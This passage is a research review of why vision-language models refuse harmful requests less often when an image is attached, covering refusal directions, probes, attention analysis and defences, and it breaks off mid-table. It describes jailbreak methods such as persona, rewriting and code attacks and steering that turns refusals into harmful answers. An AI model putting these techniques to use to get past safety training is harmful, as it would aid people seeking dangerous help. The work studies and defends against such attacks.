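The refusal signal can also change in timing. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, followed it from layer to layer with a measure based on words instead of average activations. They collected tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", and built a vector $v$ with one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary: 1 for a refusal token and 0 for any other. At each layer they took the activation $h_l$ at the last position and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses only after its final layer to score possible next tokens. The refusal signal at layer $l$ is the cosine between those scores and $v$:

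$$F_l = \cos(h_l W_U,\; v)$$

A high value means that the model would favour refusal words if it had to answer from that layer. In a small set of inputs, the difference in this value between safe and unsafe inputs grew in the middle layers and shrank again towards the final layers.

Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal. Indirect versions, worded to get around refusal, produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers. Adding generated images moved the peak for indirect requests even later. Attacks succeeded more often on requests whose signal peaked later.

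Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of combining an image with text, but in their own comparison the delay appeared only when the image accompanied indirect wording. Direct harmful requests with matching generated images kept a strong signal across the layers, much like direct requests in text. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result, in which openly harmful wording kept the refusal coordinate high despite the image.

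A late peak doesn't necessarily mean that the model starts to process the harm late, because a layer can hold information that leads to refusal before the unembedding matrix would turn it into "sorry". The *HiddenDetect* measure tracks refusal wording, which Arditi and colleagues tried to keep out of their refusal direction, so its timing is not directly comparable with that of a projection onto a difference in means.

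### A shift or a loss of separation

Images could shift activations along the refusal direction in two ways that call for different repairs. Suppose that in text, harmful requests are at 4 along this direction and harmless ones at 0, and that the model refuses anything above 2. If an image subtracts 2.5 from both, harmful requests move to 1.5 and harmless ones to −2.5. The model now complies with everything, but the gap is still 4, and adding 2.5 back would restore the original positions. If the image instead moves harmful requests to 1.2 and harmless ones to 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.4, and ordinary variation between requests would keep any threshold from separating them well.

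Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, argue that the gap between harmful and harmless inputs shrinks when the inputs are multimodal. They measure this gap along a refusal direction derived from text and call it conditional refusal separability. They also estimate a drift direction, the direction in which the modality moves activations. Stronger drift consistently went with lower separability and a higher attack success rate. They call this result safety geometry collapse. They tested safety on both image and audio benchmarks.

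After finding that drift correlates with separability, Guo and colleagues counteracted the estimated drift with a fixed strength, which restored separability and made the model safer. This intervention is better evidence that drift has a causal role than sorting requests by outcome, although the correction might also help by pushing activations towards refusal in general.

Zou and colleagues' probes labelled 70% of harmful picture inputs "safe", which could result from a shift, a shrinking gap or both. The probes they trained on picture inputs reached only about 65% accuracy, which suggests that the gap had shrunk as well.

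### Harmless and harmful pictures push the same way

If the presence of an image causes the drift, harmless and harmful images should cause it alike. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, using five VLMs at three depths each, or 15 model-layer combinations in total. They took requests that a model refused as text and subtracted the activation without an image from the activation with one. They didn't replace the missing image with a caption, so the text was the same in both cases. They did this separately for benign images and for images from 11 kinds of attack, using 100 to 194 requests per combination.

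For each kind of image, they averaged the shifts into one direction. In every combination, every request's shift had a positive cosine with that average. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine was 0.68 for benign images and 0.66 for attack images. Random vectors of that dimension would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative.

The table gives the cosine between the average shift from benign images and the average shift from attack images.

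| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Attack images and benign images push activations in much the same direction, which fits the finding that a blank image alone weakens refusal in LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the presence of an image and that the distance along it distinguishes an attack from a benign picture. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images produced larger shifts than benign ones.

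The evidence about distance is weaker than the evidence about direction. To locate the difference between attack and benign images, the team trained probes that each used a single number. Position along the shared direction gave an average score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The length of the component perpendicular to that direction gave 0.59. Position did better in 12 of the 15 combinations, but a probe scoring 0.66 still misclassifies many images.

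Probes that used the whole activation scored about 0.99, and removing the shared direction changed that score by less than 0.01. So although distance along the shared direction helps to identify attack images, nearly all the information that separates them from benign ones is also available in the rest of the activation. The single-number test missed this information because it used only the length of the perpendicular part, not its direction.

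Telling the model to ignore the image did not undo the shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average distance from the text-only activation grew from 20.1 to 22.3 with such an instruction, and to 24.1 with a more emphatic one. The shift's cosine with the average image direction fell from 0.62 to 0.45 and then to 0.37. The instruction apparently added its own shift and left most of the image's effect in place. The refusal rate changed little, from 15.9% to 14.3% with the plain instruction and 22.2% with the emphatic one.

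Yin and colleagues also compared the image directions of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, and found them almost perpendicular. This is little evidence about whether the two models process images differently, because separately trained networks have no shared coordinate system. Even two directions with the same function would normally be almost perpendicular.

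### Which way the audit's text direction points

Yin and colleagues computed another direction from text alone by comparing requests that the model refused with requests that it answered. They call it CMRM-like, after the method of Liu, Shang and colleagues, although that method subtracted between text-only and blank-image activations. Yin and colleagues' method is closer to that of Arditi and colleagues, except that it groups requests by the model's response. The direction's cosine similarity with the shift from benign images was positive in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65.

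The meaning of that number depends on which way the refusal direction points. Yin and colleagues describe the direction as the mean difference between refused and complied prompts. If they subtracted complied from refused, it would point towards refusal, and a positive cosine would mean that images push models towards refusal. That would contradict Zou and colleagues, even in a LLaVA model that both teams tested.

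The steering results suggest that the direction has the opposite sign. When the team subtracted it from activations on image inputs, refusals rose by 17 percentage points on average. They rose in 13 of the 15 combinations and stayed the same in the other two. Subtracting a vector that pointed towards refusal should have lowered refusals, so this one must point towards compliance, which matches the paper's description of an axis running from refusal to compliance. With that sign, the images push activations partly towards compliance, which agrees with Zou and colleagues.

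A cosine of 0.35 means that about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction, with a range of 3% to 42%. Most of the movement is perpendicular to that direction and may carry ordinary visual information. Zou and colleagues report a higher value, above 0.7, but it covers only successful attacks, and their captions cancelled some of the content that a picture adds. Yin and colleagues used inputs with no image as their comparison, which leaves all of that content in the shift.

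Yin and colleagues report a probability of about 0.00003 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance. That calculation treats the 15 combinations as independent, but they come from only five models, and the three from each model share its residual stream. Counting each model once gives $0.5^5$, or about 0.03, so the pattern is still unlikely to arise by chance.

The choice of requests also favours movement towards compliance. The model had refused every request in the test as text, so adding an image could only leave the refusal in place or remove it. This excluded requests that a model answers as text but refuses with an image, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with many borderline requests.

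### Images that lean towards refusal

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports what looks like the opposite result. Its refusal direction points from the average activation of accepted text requests to that of refused ones. The models had to caption safe and unsafe images from the VISU dataset. In Gemma 3 4B, both kinds of image projected strongly onto the refusal side.

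The paper measures how well the direction tells the two kinds apart with a separation score, where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \text{mean}_{\text{unsafe}} \cos(h, \hat{r}) - \text{mean}_{\text{safe}} \cos(h, \hat{r})$$

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B. The same problem appeared in a steering experiment on Gemma 3. When the researchers doubled each activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 10, the model refused 96.4% of safe inputs. Doubling a component that pointed towards acceptance should have made those refusals less likely.

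The researchers ran randomly coloured images through each model, averaged the activations and subtracted this average, $\mu$, from every picture's activation to remove whatever all pictures have in common. After this re-centring, unsafe pictures projected towards refusal and safe ones towards acceptance. The separation score rose in all three models.

Some of that rise is arithmetic. Subtracting one vector from every activation cannot change the gap between two average projections:

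$$(\bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu)\cdot\hat{r} - (\bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \mu)\cdot\hat{r} = \bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}}\cdot\hat{r} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}\cdot\hat{r}$$

The score uses cosines, which also depend on the activation's length, so removing a large component that all pictures share shortens the vectors and makes the same gap look bigger. Re-centring shows that safe and unsafe pictures already differed along the refusal direction and that a common offset hid the difference. It does not establish how wide the gap is compared with text, which is what matters for Guo and colleagues' claim of collapse.

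The same arithmetic applies to their intervention. If it subtracts a fixed vector from every activation, the gap in projections at that layer doesn't change, and a real recovery can only appear in later layers, which respond nonlinearly to the corrected activations.

### How far the results conflict

Zou and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* all measure activations at the last token of the input, so token position does not explain their different results. The sign convention accounts for the apparent conflict over the 0.35 cosine. The studies differ more in their baselines and models.

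| Source | Models | Image activations compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | The request with a caption instead of the picture | Harmful requests move away from refusal |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral | The same request without an image | Requests refused as text move towards compliance |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-12B | The same image with openly harmful wording | Innocent wording sits further from refusal |
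| *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* | Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B, InternVL 3.5 8B | The zero point of activation space | All pictures lean towards refusal |

The zero point in the last row causes the most confusion. Zero has no special meaning on the refusal axis, and even harmless text can have a positive projection. Suppose harmful text projects to 9 and harmless text to 5, with the boundary at 7. With pictures, harmful requests project to 6.5 and harmless ones to 6. Both projections are still positive, as in Gemma 3, but the harmful requests have moved 2.5 away from refusal and crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, as in LLaVA. The gap between harmful and harmless requests has shrunk from 4 to 0.5, which is a collapse in Guo and colleagues' sense. If coloured images average 6.2, subtracting that value puts the harmful requests at 0.3 and the harmless ones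 at −0.2, so their signs differ although the gap is still 0.5.

All four findings could therefore hold in a single model, though they may not. The raw lean towards refusal might be a real effect in newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions*, refuses more borderline requests when a blank image accompanies them. Gemma 3 fits this reading poorly, because its 4B version showed the strongest lean but a blank image had little effect on the 12B version's refusals. Captioning also differs from a harmful text request with a picture attached, because in captioning the picture is the only thing the model could object to.

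Neither Zou and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues measured the shift in a model known to become stricter with a blank image, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers could take borderline requests that this model answers as text, record its activations with and without a white canvas, and project the difference onto a refusal direction from the same model. If the refusal direction explains both weaker and stricter refusal, the difference should point towards refusal and be largest for the requests that the model stops answering when the canvas is added.

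## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and still complies

When a picture shifts a model away from refusing a harmful request, the model may have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm as clearly as before and answer anyway. Zou and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call safety perception distortion, where the image makes the model represent the request as safer than it is. Wei and colleagues favour the second, which they call the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. The first explanation implies that the model has to learn to detect harm in pictures, and the second that it needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

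### When a picture replaces the harmful words

The main evidence that the model misses the harm comes from probes that Zou and colleagues trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate when trained and tested on captions, but only about 65% accurate when trained and tested on pictures. A probe trained on pictures can adjust to a shift that all pictures share, so the low accuracy suggests that the activations for harmful and harmless requests had become mixed together.

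The harmful content in these inputs was in the picture. A text such as "How to make this product?" is harmful only if the picture shows something like a bomb, so the model has to identify the object, connect it with the word "this" and judge whether the request is harmful. A caption identifies the object for the model. The drop from 90% to 65% could reflect a failure at any of these three steps.

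The choice of token also matters. Zou and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that text activations at this token group by the response the model is about to give, not by whether the request is harmful. If the model was about to answer most of the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones, the activations for both would look alike there even if the model had represented the harm at an earlier token.

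### When the harmful words stay in the text

Wei and colleagues left the harmful request in the text and added a picture, so the model did not need the picture to recognise the harm. They used 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 ordinary questions about images. They divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it gave a harmful answer to ("jailbroken").

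They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which activations vary most. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first axis separated benign inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Jailbroken inputs were therefore separate from benign inputs, although the model answered both. Probes trained to distinguish the three groups (benign, refused and jailbroken) were almost perfect in the middle and later layers. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B showed the same three groups.

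The team defined a jailbreak direction $d$ at each layer as the difference between the average jailbroken and average refused activations, scaled to length one:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jailbroken}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}$$

If $h(x)$ is the activation for a request with its image and $h(x')$ the activation for the same text alone, the image moves the request along this direction by

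$$s(x) = (h(x) - h(x'))^\top d$$

Fifty jailbroken and fifty refused examples were enough to estimate $d$. To reduce labelling errors, the team kept an example only if a keyword list and two safety classifiers gave it the same label.

They tested the direction's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B by changing activations while keeping the inputs and weights fixed. First they subtracted some or all of the movement $s(x)d$ whenever it was more than a fifth as long as the total shift caused by the image. They developed this subtraction into a defence called JRS-Rem. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

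| Share of the movement removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Four fifths | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| All | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

In the other half of the experiment, they took harmful requests that the model had refused and pushed them along $d$. A push half as large as the average movement in successful jailbreaks turned 67.7% of the refusals into harmful answers. A push of the full average size turned 79.9%, and a push 1.5 times that size turned 80.1%. Pushes of equal length in random directions turned at most 1.6%.

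The intervention is strong evidence that this direction influences whether LLaVA refuses, but much weaker evidence that the model recognises the harm when it complies. The vector $d$ contains every average difference between refused and jailbroken inputs, including any difference in how harmful they seem to the model. If jailbroken requests seemed safer, pushing refused requests along $d$ would make them seem safer too, and the model would comply, as Zou and colleagues would expect. To separate the explanations, the team would have to show that the harmfulness signal stays high after the push.

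The two studies could also both be right about their own inputs. A model may overlook a bomb in a picture and still recognise the word "bomb" in a request. Wei and colleagues extended their analysis to innocently worded requests, and the jailbreak direction still distinguished refused from jailbroken inputs well. But because a picture alone might be ambiguous, they paired those requests with images that included the harmful keywords in print, so the model could recognise the harm without inferring it from the scene.

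### Probes that may detect the coming answer

The separation between refused and jailbroken inputs may not involve recognition of harm. Wei and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, sorted harmful inputs by whether the model refused or complied, and measured activations at the last token. Activations there should reflect the coming reply, whatever its cause.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested the difference between a text prompt's harmfulness and its outcome. They trained a classifier to score harmfulness from attention measurements taken before the model wrote anything. They then wrapped 100 harmful requests in text designed to get past refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27 of them.

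The harmfulness score still separated wrapped harmful prompts from wrapped harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 means no separation. When Luo and colleagues used the same score to compare the 27 successful attacks with the 73 failures, the AUROC was 0.220, meaning that the successful attack had the lower harmfulness score in most pairs. They also trained a second classifier on the same internal measurements to predict whether an attack would succeed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930.

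The outcome was therefore detectable before generation, but harmfulness predicted it poorly. A probe that separates refused from jailbroken inputs does not necessarily detect whether the model recognises the harm. The reversed ranking also gives some support to the missed-harm account, at least for text attacks on this model, because the harmfulness classifier rated the successful attacks as safer than the failed ones.

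Wei and colleagues' comparison of jailbroken and benign inputs avoids part of this problem, because the model answers both. But the benign inputs came from LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset used to train LLaVA, while the harmful ones came from safety benchmarks full of computer-generated pictures and printed keywords, so the first axis may partly separate two styles of dataset. A fairer test would use the same pictures and similar wording in both harmful and harmless requests.

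### Harm that probes detect but refusal may not use

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) ran a better-matched test of this kind in *Compositional Unalignment*. They used 167 pairs from the SIUO benchmark, each made up of a picture and a question that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one pair, a tired person asks about lying down to sleep in a beautiful place, and the picture shows railway tracks. For comparison, they replaced the picture, the question or both with harmless substitutes.

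They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse the dangerous combinations. Then they used nine standard methods to find directions that distinguished these combinations from the harmless ones. Several methods separated the two groups perfectly on held-out examples. One of them, INLP, finds a direction that identifies the concept, removes that direction and searches again. After four rounds, a linear classifier could no longer recover the concept from what remained.

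If refusal depended on these directions, ablating them should have stopped the model from refusing. Before ablation, the model gave safe replies to 76.2% of 80 dangerous combinations. Ablating the four INLP directions lowered that rate by only 2.5 percentage points, while ablating four random directions lowered it by 10.5. Some other methods produced larger drops, but mostly by making the text incoherent. After ablation with LEACE, for example, only 5.5% of replies were still well-formed.

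Lee and colleagues conclude that recognising harm and refusing are causally decoupled, which may be too strong. Activations vary little along some of the directions that detect harm best, so ablating them barely changes the network's state. The model could also represent the danger in a nonlinear form that survives the ablation. Still, the result shows why an accurate harm probe is poor evidence about the cause of refusal. When the team instead chose a direction for its effect on the model's tendency to refuse rather than comply, steering along it reduced the safe rate to 18.7% and left nearly all replies coherent.

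### Warnings inside harmful answers

A model's replies might show whether it recognised the harm. Wei and colleagues found that a substantial share of jailbroken answers contained safety warnings, even when the text of the request sounded innocent. They counted any answer that included a phrase from a list. Some of these phrases, such as "illegal" and "unethical", plausibly indicate that the model recognised a problem, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", occur in almost any set of instructions.

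In the paper's own example, a harmful answer about hacking, the phrase "it is essential to" appears in advice on avoiding detection, not in a warning. The answer does end with a reminder that hacking is illegal, so the list can also match genuine warnings. It is hard to tell how common genuine warnings are without a count that excludes the generic phrases.

Phrase matching can also mislabel refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used a language model to check replies to prompts where one model's refusal label differed from most other models' labels. Most of the phrase-based labels for OLMoE-1B-7B on these prompts were wrong.

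Lee and colleagues use a more careful method for openly harmful requests. A judge model, which sees the picture, the request and the reply, decides whether the reply shows awareness of the specific hazard. In a separate call it decides whether the reply withheld the help requested. The two decisions give four outcomes:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
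| Showed no recognition | Blind refusal | Deflection |

A single safety score would count a refusal as a success even if the model could no longer understand the request and was refusing indiscriminately. The method still depends on what the model writes, so if a model recognised a hazard but answered without mentioning it, the judge would record that the model had missed it.

### Asking models about the harm separately

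When a model's response doesn't show whether it recognises the harm, researchers can ask about the harm in a separate prompt. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *V-DEAL* with six video models and 5,020 videos from three safety benchmarks. They paired harmful videos with either openly harmful questions or innocent-sounding questions on the same topic. The innocent wording raised the average attack success rate from 35.84% to 48.33% and cut the refusal rate from 53.05% to 14.22%.

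The paper's abstract reports that the models recognised harmful video content with over 81% accuracy. That figure is the weakest model's score on four facts about the scene: its setting, the number of people, any physical contact and any visible weapon. A model can identify a knife and an indoor setting without judging that anything harmful is happening. The test prompt also identified the video as coming from a harmful-content benchmark, a hint an ordinary user would not give.

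A smaller check on 300 videos is more relevant. The team compared each model's description of the harmful intent with a reference, and 89.94% of the descriptions matched it at least partly. The models missed the intent in the other 10% or so. If the 300 videos are typical, those misses could explain at most about 10 of the 48 percentage points of attack success. In the other successful attacks, the model could identify the harm when asked but still gave a harmful answer to the original question.

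That is good evidence that the models could recognise the harm, but it does not prove that they did so while answering, because a question about intent directs them to information they might otherwise ignore.

The team also projected activations onto a refusal direction they computed from other safety datasets. In all six models, harmful videos with innocent questions scored lower than harmful questions in text alone. In four models, they scored higher than innocent questions without a video, which suggests that the harmful video pushed activations towards refusal, but less than harmful words did.

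The two exceptions were Qwen models, and their text-only baseline was unusual. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91% of the innocent questions when no video was attached, possibly because the questions referred to the missing video. So many refusals would raise the baseline's refusal score, so the lower score with a video doesn't show that the harmful scenes had no effect.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues told the models to describe the visual evidence and use it in deciding whether to refuse. Average attack success on half of the videos fell to 0.80%. This fits the idea that the models could recognise the harm but did not normally act on it. However, the same prompt might also make a model refuse harmless videos, in which case the drop would be weaker evidence that the models recognised the harm.

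Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found that models sometimes missed the harm and sometimes recognised it but still complied. Their benchmark has 2,902 first-person videos with spoken harmful requests. In separate prompts, they asked nine models what the user wanted to do and what harm could follow. A model counted as understanding a request only if it identified the action and enough of the harm. The table shows results for six of the models as percentages of all requests.

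| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Not understood, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Missed harm was the most common outcome in all seven open models tested. VITA-1.5 understood only about 13% of the requests that it answered harmfully, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B understood 43%. Gemini 3 Flash understood 62%, so it gave most of its harmful answers even though it could explain the harm.

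Across all models, refusal rates were 50.2% for requests the model understood and 24.4% for those it didn't. That comparison exaggerates the effect of understanding, because Muse Spark both understood and refused far more requests than the other models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about 30% of the requests it understood and about 18% of those it didn't. Understanding helped, but this model still answered most of the requests it understood.

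### Separate suppression in text

Text-only attacks show that a model can lose its harmfulness signal or its refusal signal without losing the other. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack. DAN has the model adopt a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as code. At layer 27, where the two directions are well separated, the effect on the two signals differed between attacks.

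| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona attack matches Wei and colleagues' account of images, in which the model represents the harm but does not refuse. The code attack is closer to Zou and colleagues' account, in which the request looks harmless and so does not trigger a refusal. An image could plausibly act either way, depending on whether the words state the harm or only the picture shows it.

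The rewriting attack does not fit either account well, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present before the reply. Chua and colleagues suggest that successful attacks suppress one direction or the other, but if the refusal direction alone decided the outcome, the model should have refused these requests. A projection at one late layer may not capture the whole decision.

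The warnings in jailbroken answers have another possible explanation. In the last column of the table, both signals became stronger during the first 32 tokens of the reply, even after attacks that had hidden the harm in the prompt. A model could therefore miss the harm in a request, begin to answer, and recognise the danger only in its own text. A warning at the end of such an answer would be genuine but would not show that the model had recognised the harm before it complied. However, Chua and colleagues derived the harmfulness direction used during the reply by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may partly track the subject of the text the model is writing, whether or not the model represents that text as harmful.

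## Whether images draw attention away from the harmful content

The last token of the prompt gets its information about the request through attention. If an image changes what that token attends to, a model could miss harm that only the image shows, or respond too weakly to harm stated in words. Giving the image more influence over the reply would address the first problem, and giving it less would address the second.

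At each attention head, the last position has a query vector $q$, and every position $j$ it can read has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head scores each position by $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and adds up the weighted values:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j v_j$$

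If adding an image leaves the text scores unchanged, every text weight shrinks by the same factor. When the image receives 60% of the total weight, a harmful word's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.06, and its contribution to $o$ falls in proportion. The weights don't fully measure influence, because a token with a small weight can have a large value vector. An image that comes before the text can also change the keys and values of the request's words, which attend to the image before the last token attends to them.

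Under the neglect account, the model gives too little weight to the harmful part of a picture, which matters when the text refers only to "this item" and the picture shows a weapon. When the harm is already in the text, the dilution account is the relevant one. Under this account, image tokens reduce the weight given to harmful words or contribute something that overrides them.

### Too little attention to the harmful part of the picture

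In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" about ordinary objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as firearms. They mapped the attention from the words to each image patch, averaged over the three heads with the strongest attention. The dangerous object received little attention, whereas the word "bomb" in a text request received a lot.

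The maps show individual examples. Ordinary objects also received little attention, so LLaVA's low attention was not specific to dangerous objects. The three heads may have no role in refusal, because the team chose them for their attention strength rather than for what they write to the refusal direction.

Xiao and colleagues found that, in the layers they associate with refusal, harmful words received an average of 16.23% of the attention that went to text, while harmful image patches received an average of 2.98% of the attention that went to the image. These are shares of different totals. If attention were spread evenly, an object covering 3% of the patches would receive 3% of the image's share, and two harmful words in a request of twelve would receive 17% of the text's share. Without a count of the harmful tokens in each case, the gap does not show that harmful content in images gets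 disproportionately little attention. The study also compared text requests that models reliably refuse with image requests that had already got past refusal, so the groups differed in outcome as well as in form.

### Describing the picture in words

Park and colleagues then measured how well the last token's activations separated requests about dangerous objects from requests about ordinary ones. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which grows when two groups have distant averages and little spread:

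$$\mathrm{FDR} = (\mu_s - \mu_u)^\top(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_u + \epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average activations for safe and unsafe requests, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ their covariances, and $\epsilon I$ a small term that keeps the inversion stable. With 100 pictures per group, the ratio was low for the plain question, and a safety prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it. The team then had the model write one sentence about any safety-critical content in the picture and added that sentence to the question. The ratio rose, and the words attended more to the object in the maps. Adding the safety prompt now raised the ratio further.

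More attention to the picture could explain the improvement, but the added sentence also describes the harm in text. In one example, it mentions a room full of "illegal underground drug manufacturing equipment". A backbone that learned to refuse from text can react to that sentence without using the picture. Removing the picture while keeping the sentence lowered the ratio, so the picture contributed something. This does not show that extra attention was the reason.

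LLaVA wrote these descriptions itself, so it could often identify the dangerous content when asked to look for it. It may fail to connect the object with the request. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures and captions that are harmful only when combined. The models reliably identified what each part showed but failed to recognize the harm in the combination. A model could fail in this way even if it paid ample attention to the object.

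The defence that Park and colleagues built from these findings, called MoRAS, first estimates risk from the expanded question, with the description and the safety prompt. In this step the description should strengthen attention to the picture, as it did in the maps. The model generates three tokens, and the method compares their probabilities with those typical of refusals to 50 harmful text requests. The comparison gives a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1. The model then answers the original question without the added text, so nothing strengthens its attention to the picture in this second step. Instead, the method moves the final-layer activation $h$ towards the average refusal activation $\mu$ for the first three reply tokens:

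$$\tilde{h} = h + r(\mu - h)$$

When $r$ is 1, $\tilde{h}$ equals $\mu$, and the reply opens like a refusal whatever the model attends to while answering.

On FigStep, a benchmark that prints harmful requests inside pictures, the full method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) from 59.3% to 2.8%. The expanded question without steering also reached 2.8%. On SPA-VL, another benchmark, ASR fell from 47.2% to 7.1% with the expanded question and to 7.6% with the full method. The added words therefore account for the safety gain. Steering mainly helped preserve performance on ordinary visual questions. On MM-Vet, which tests such questions, the unmodified model scored 30.5, compared with 28.6 with the expanded question and 30.5 with the full method.

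*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that visual signs of risk fade across the layers of Qwen2-VL, and that strengthening them in 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens is enough for an effective defence. This is better evidence that the visual signal is too weak, because the harmful content stays in the image. But the method changes what the tokens contain, so low attention may not be the cause of the weak signal.

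### Weakening the image tokens

The dilution account implies that a model should refuse more when image tokens have less influence. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, built a defence on this idea, known as DTR. They compute a refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, but with the opposite sign to Arditi and colleagues, so their vector $d$ points away from refusal. Each image token then gets a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, starting at 1:

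$$x(\alpha) = x_{\text{text}} \,\|\, \alpha \odot x_{\text{image}}$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two sequences, and $\odot$ multiplies each image token by its own weight. With $f$ as the activation at the last token, the method searches for weights that minimise

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda \lVert f(x) - f(x(\alpha)) \rVert$$

Lowering the first term moves the activation towards refusal. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.1$, penalises large changes to the original activation, which protects answers to ordinary questions.

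The gradient of $L$ estimates how much a small change in each weight would change $L$. If weakening a token moves the activation towards refusal, the method lowers that token's weight. It takes four such steps and drops tokens whose weights fall below a threshold, which removes about a fifth of the tokens in the team's recommended setting. The model then answers using the reweighted image. The changes apply to the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for use at later positions.

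With the paper's reported optimiser and learning rate, four steps would lower a weight by only about 0.04. The share of dropped tokens hardly affected ASR, so small adjustments seem to produce most of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the image simply takes up too much attention. The adjustments may instead cancel a particular signal from the image along the refusal direction, since the gradient selects them for doing so.

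DTR cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 80.8% to 9.1% on the strongest HADES attack, and from 47.3% to 7.3% on jailbreak prompts with a blank image. A blank image has no harmful content to hide, so the second result fits the dilution account. However, the comparison has no text-only condition, so it is unclear whether DTR restored the model's normal behaviour on text or made it stricter than that.

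### Why refusals rose more than harm fell

The team measured attack success on VLGuard, a dataset that includes harmful text requests with safe or unsafe pictures, as the percentage of replies with no refusal phrase such as "I apologize" and as the percentage that GPT-4o judged harmful. The table shows both for a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, before and after DTR.

| Picture with the harmful text | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
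|---|---|---|
| Safe | 66.5 → 7.4 | 4.7 → 3.1 |
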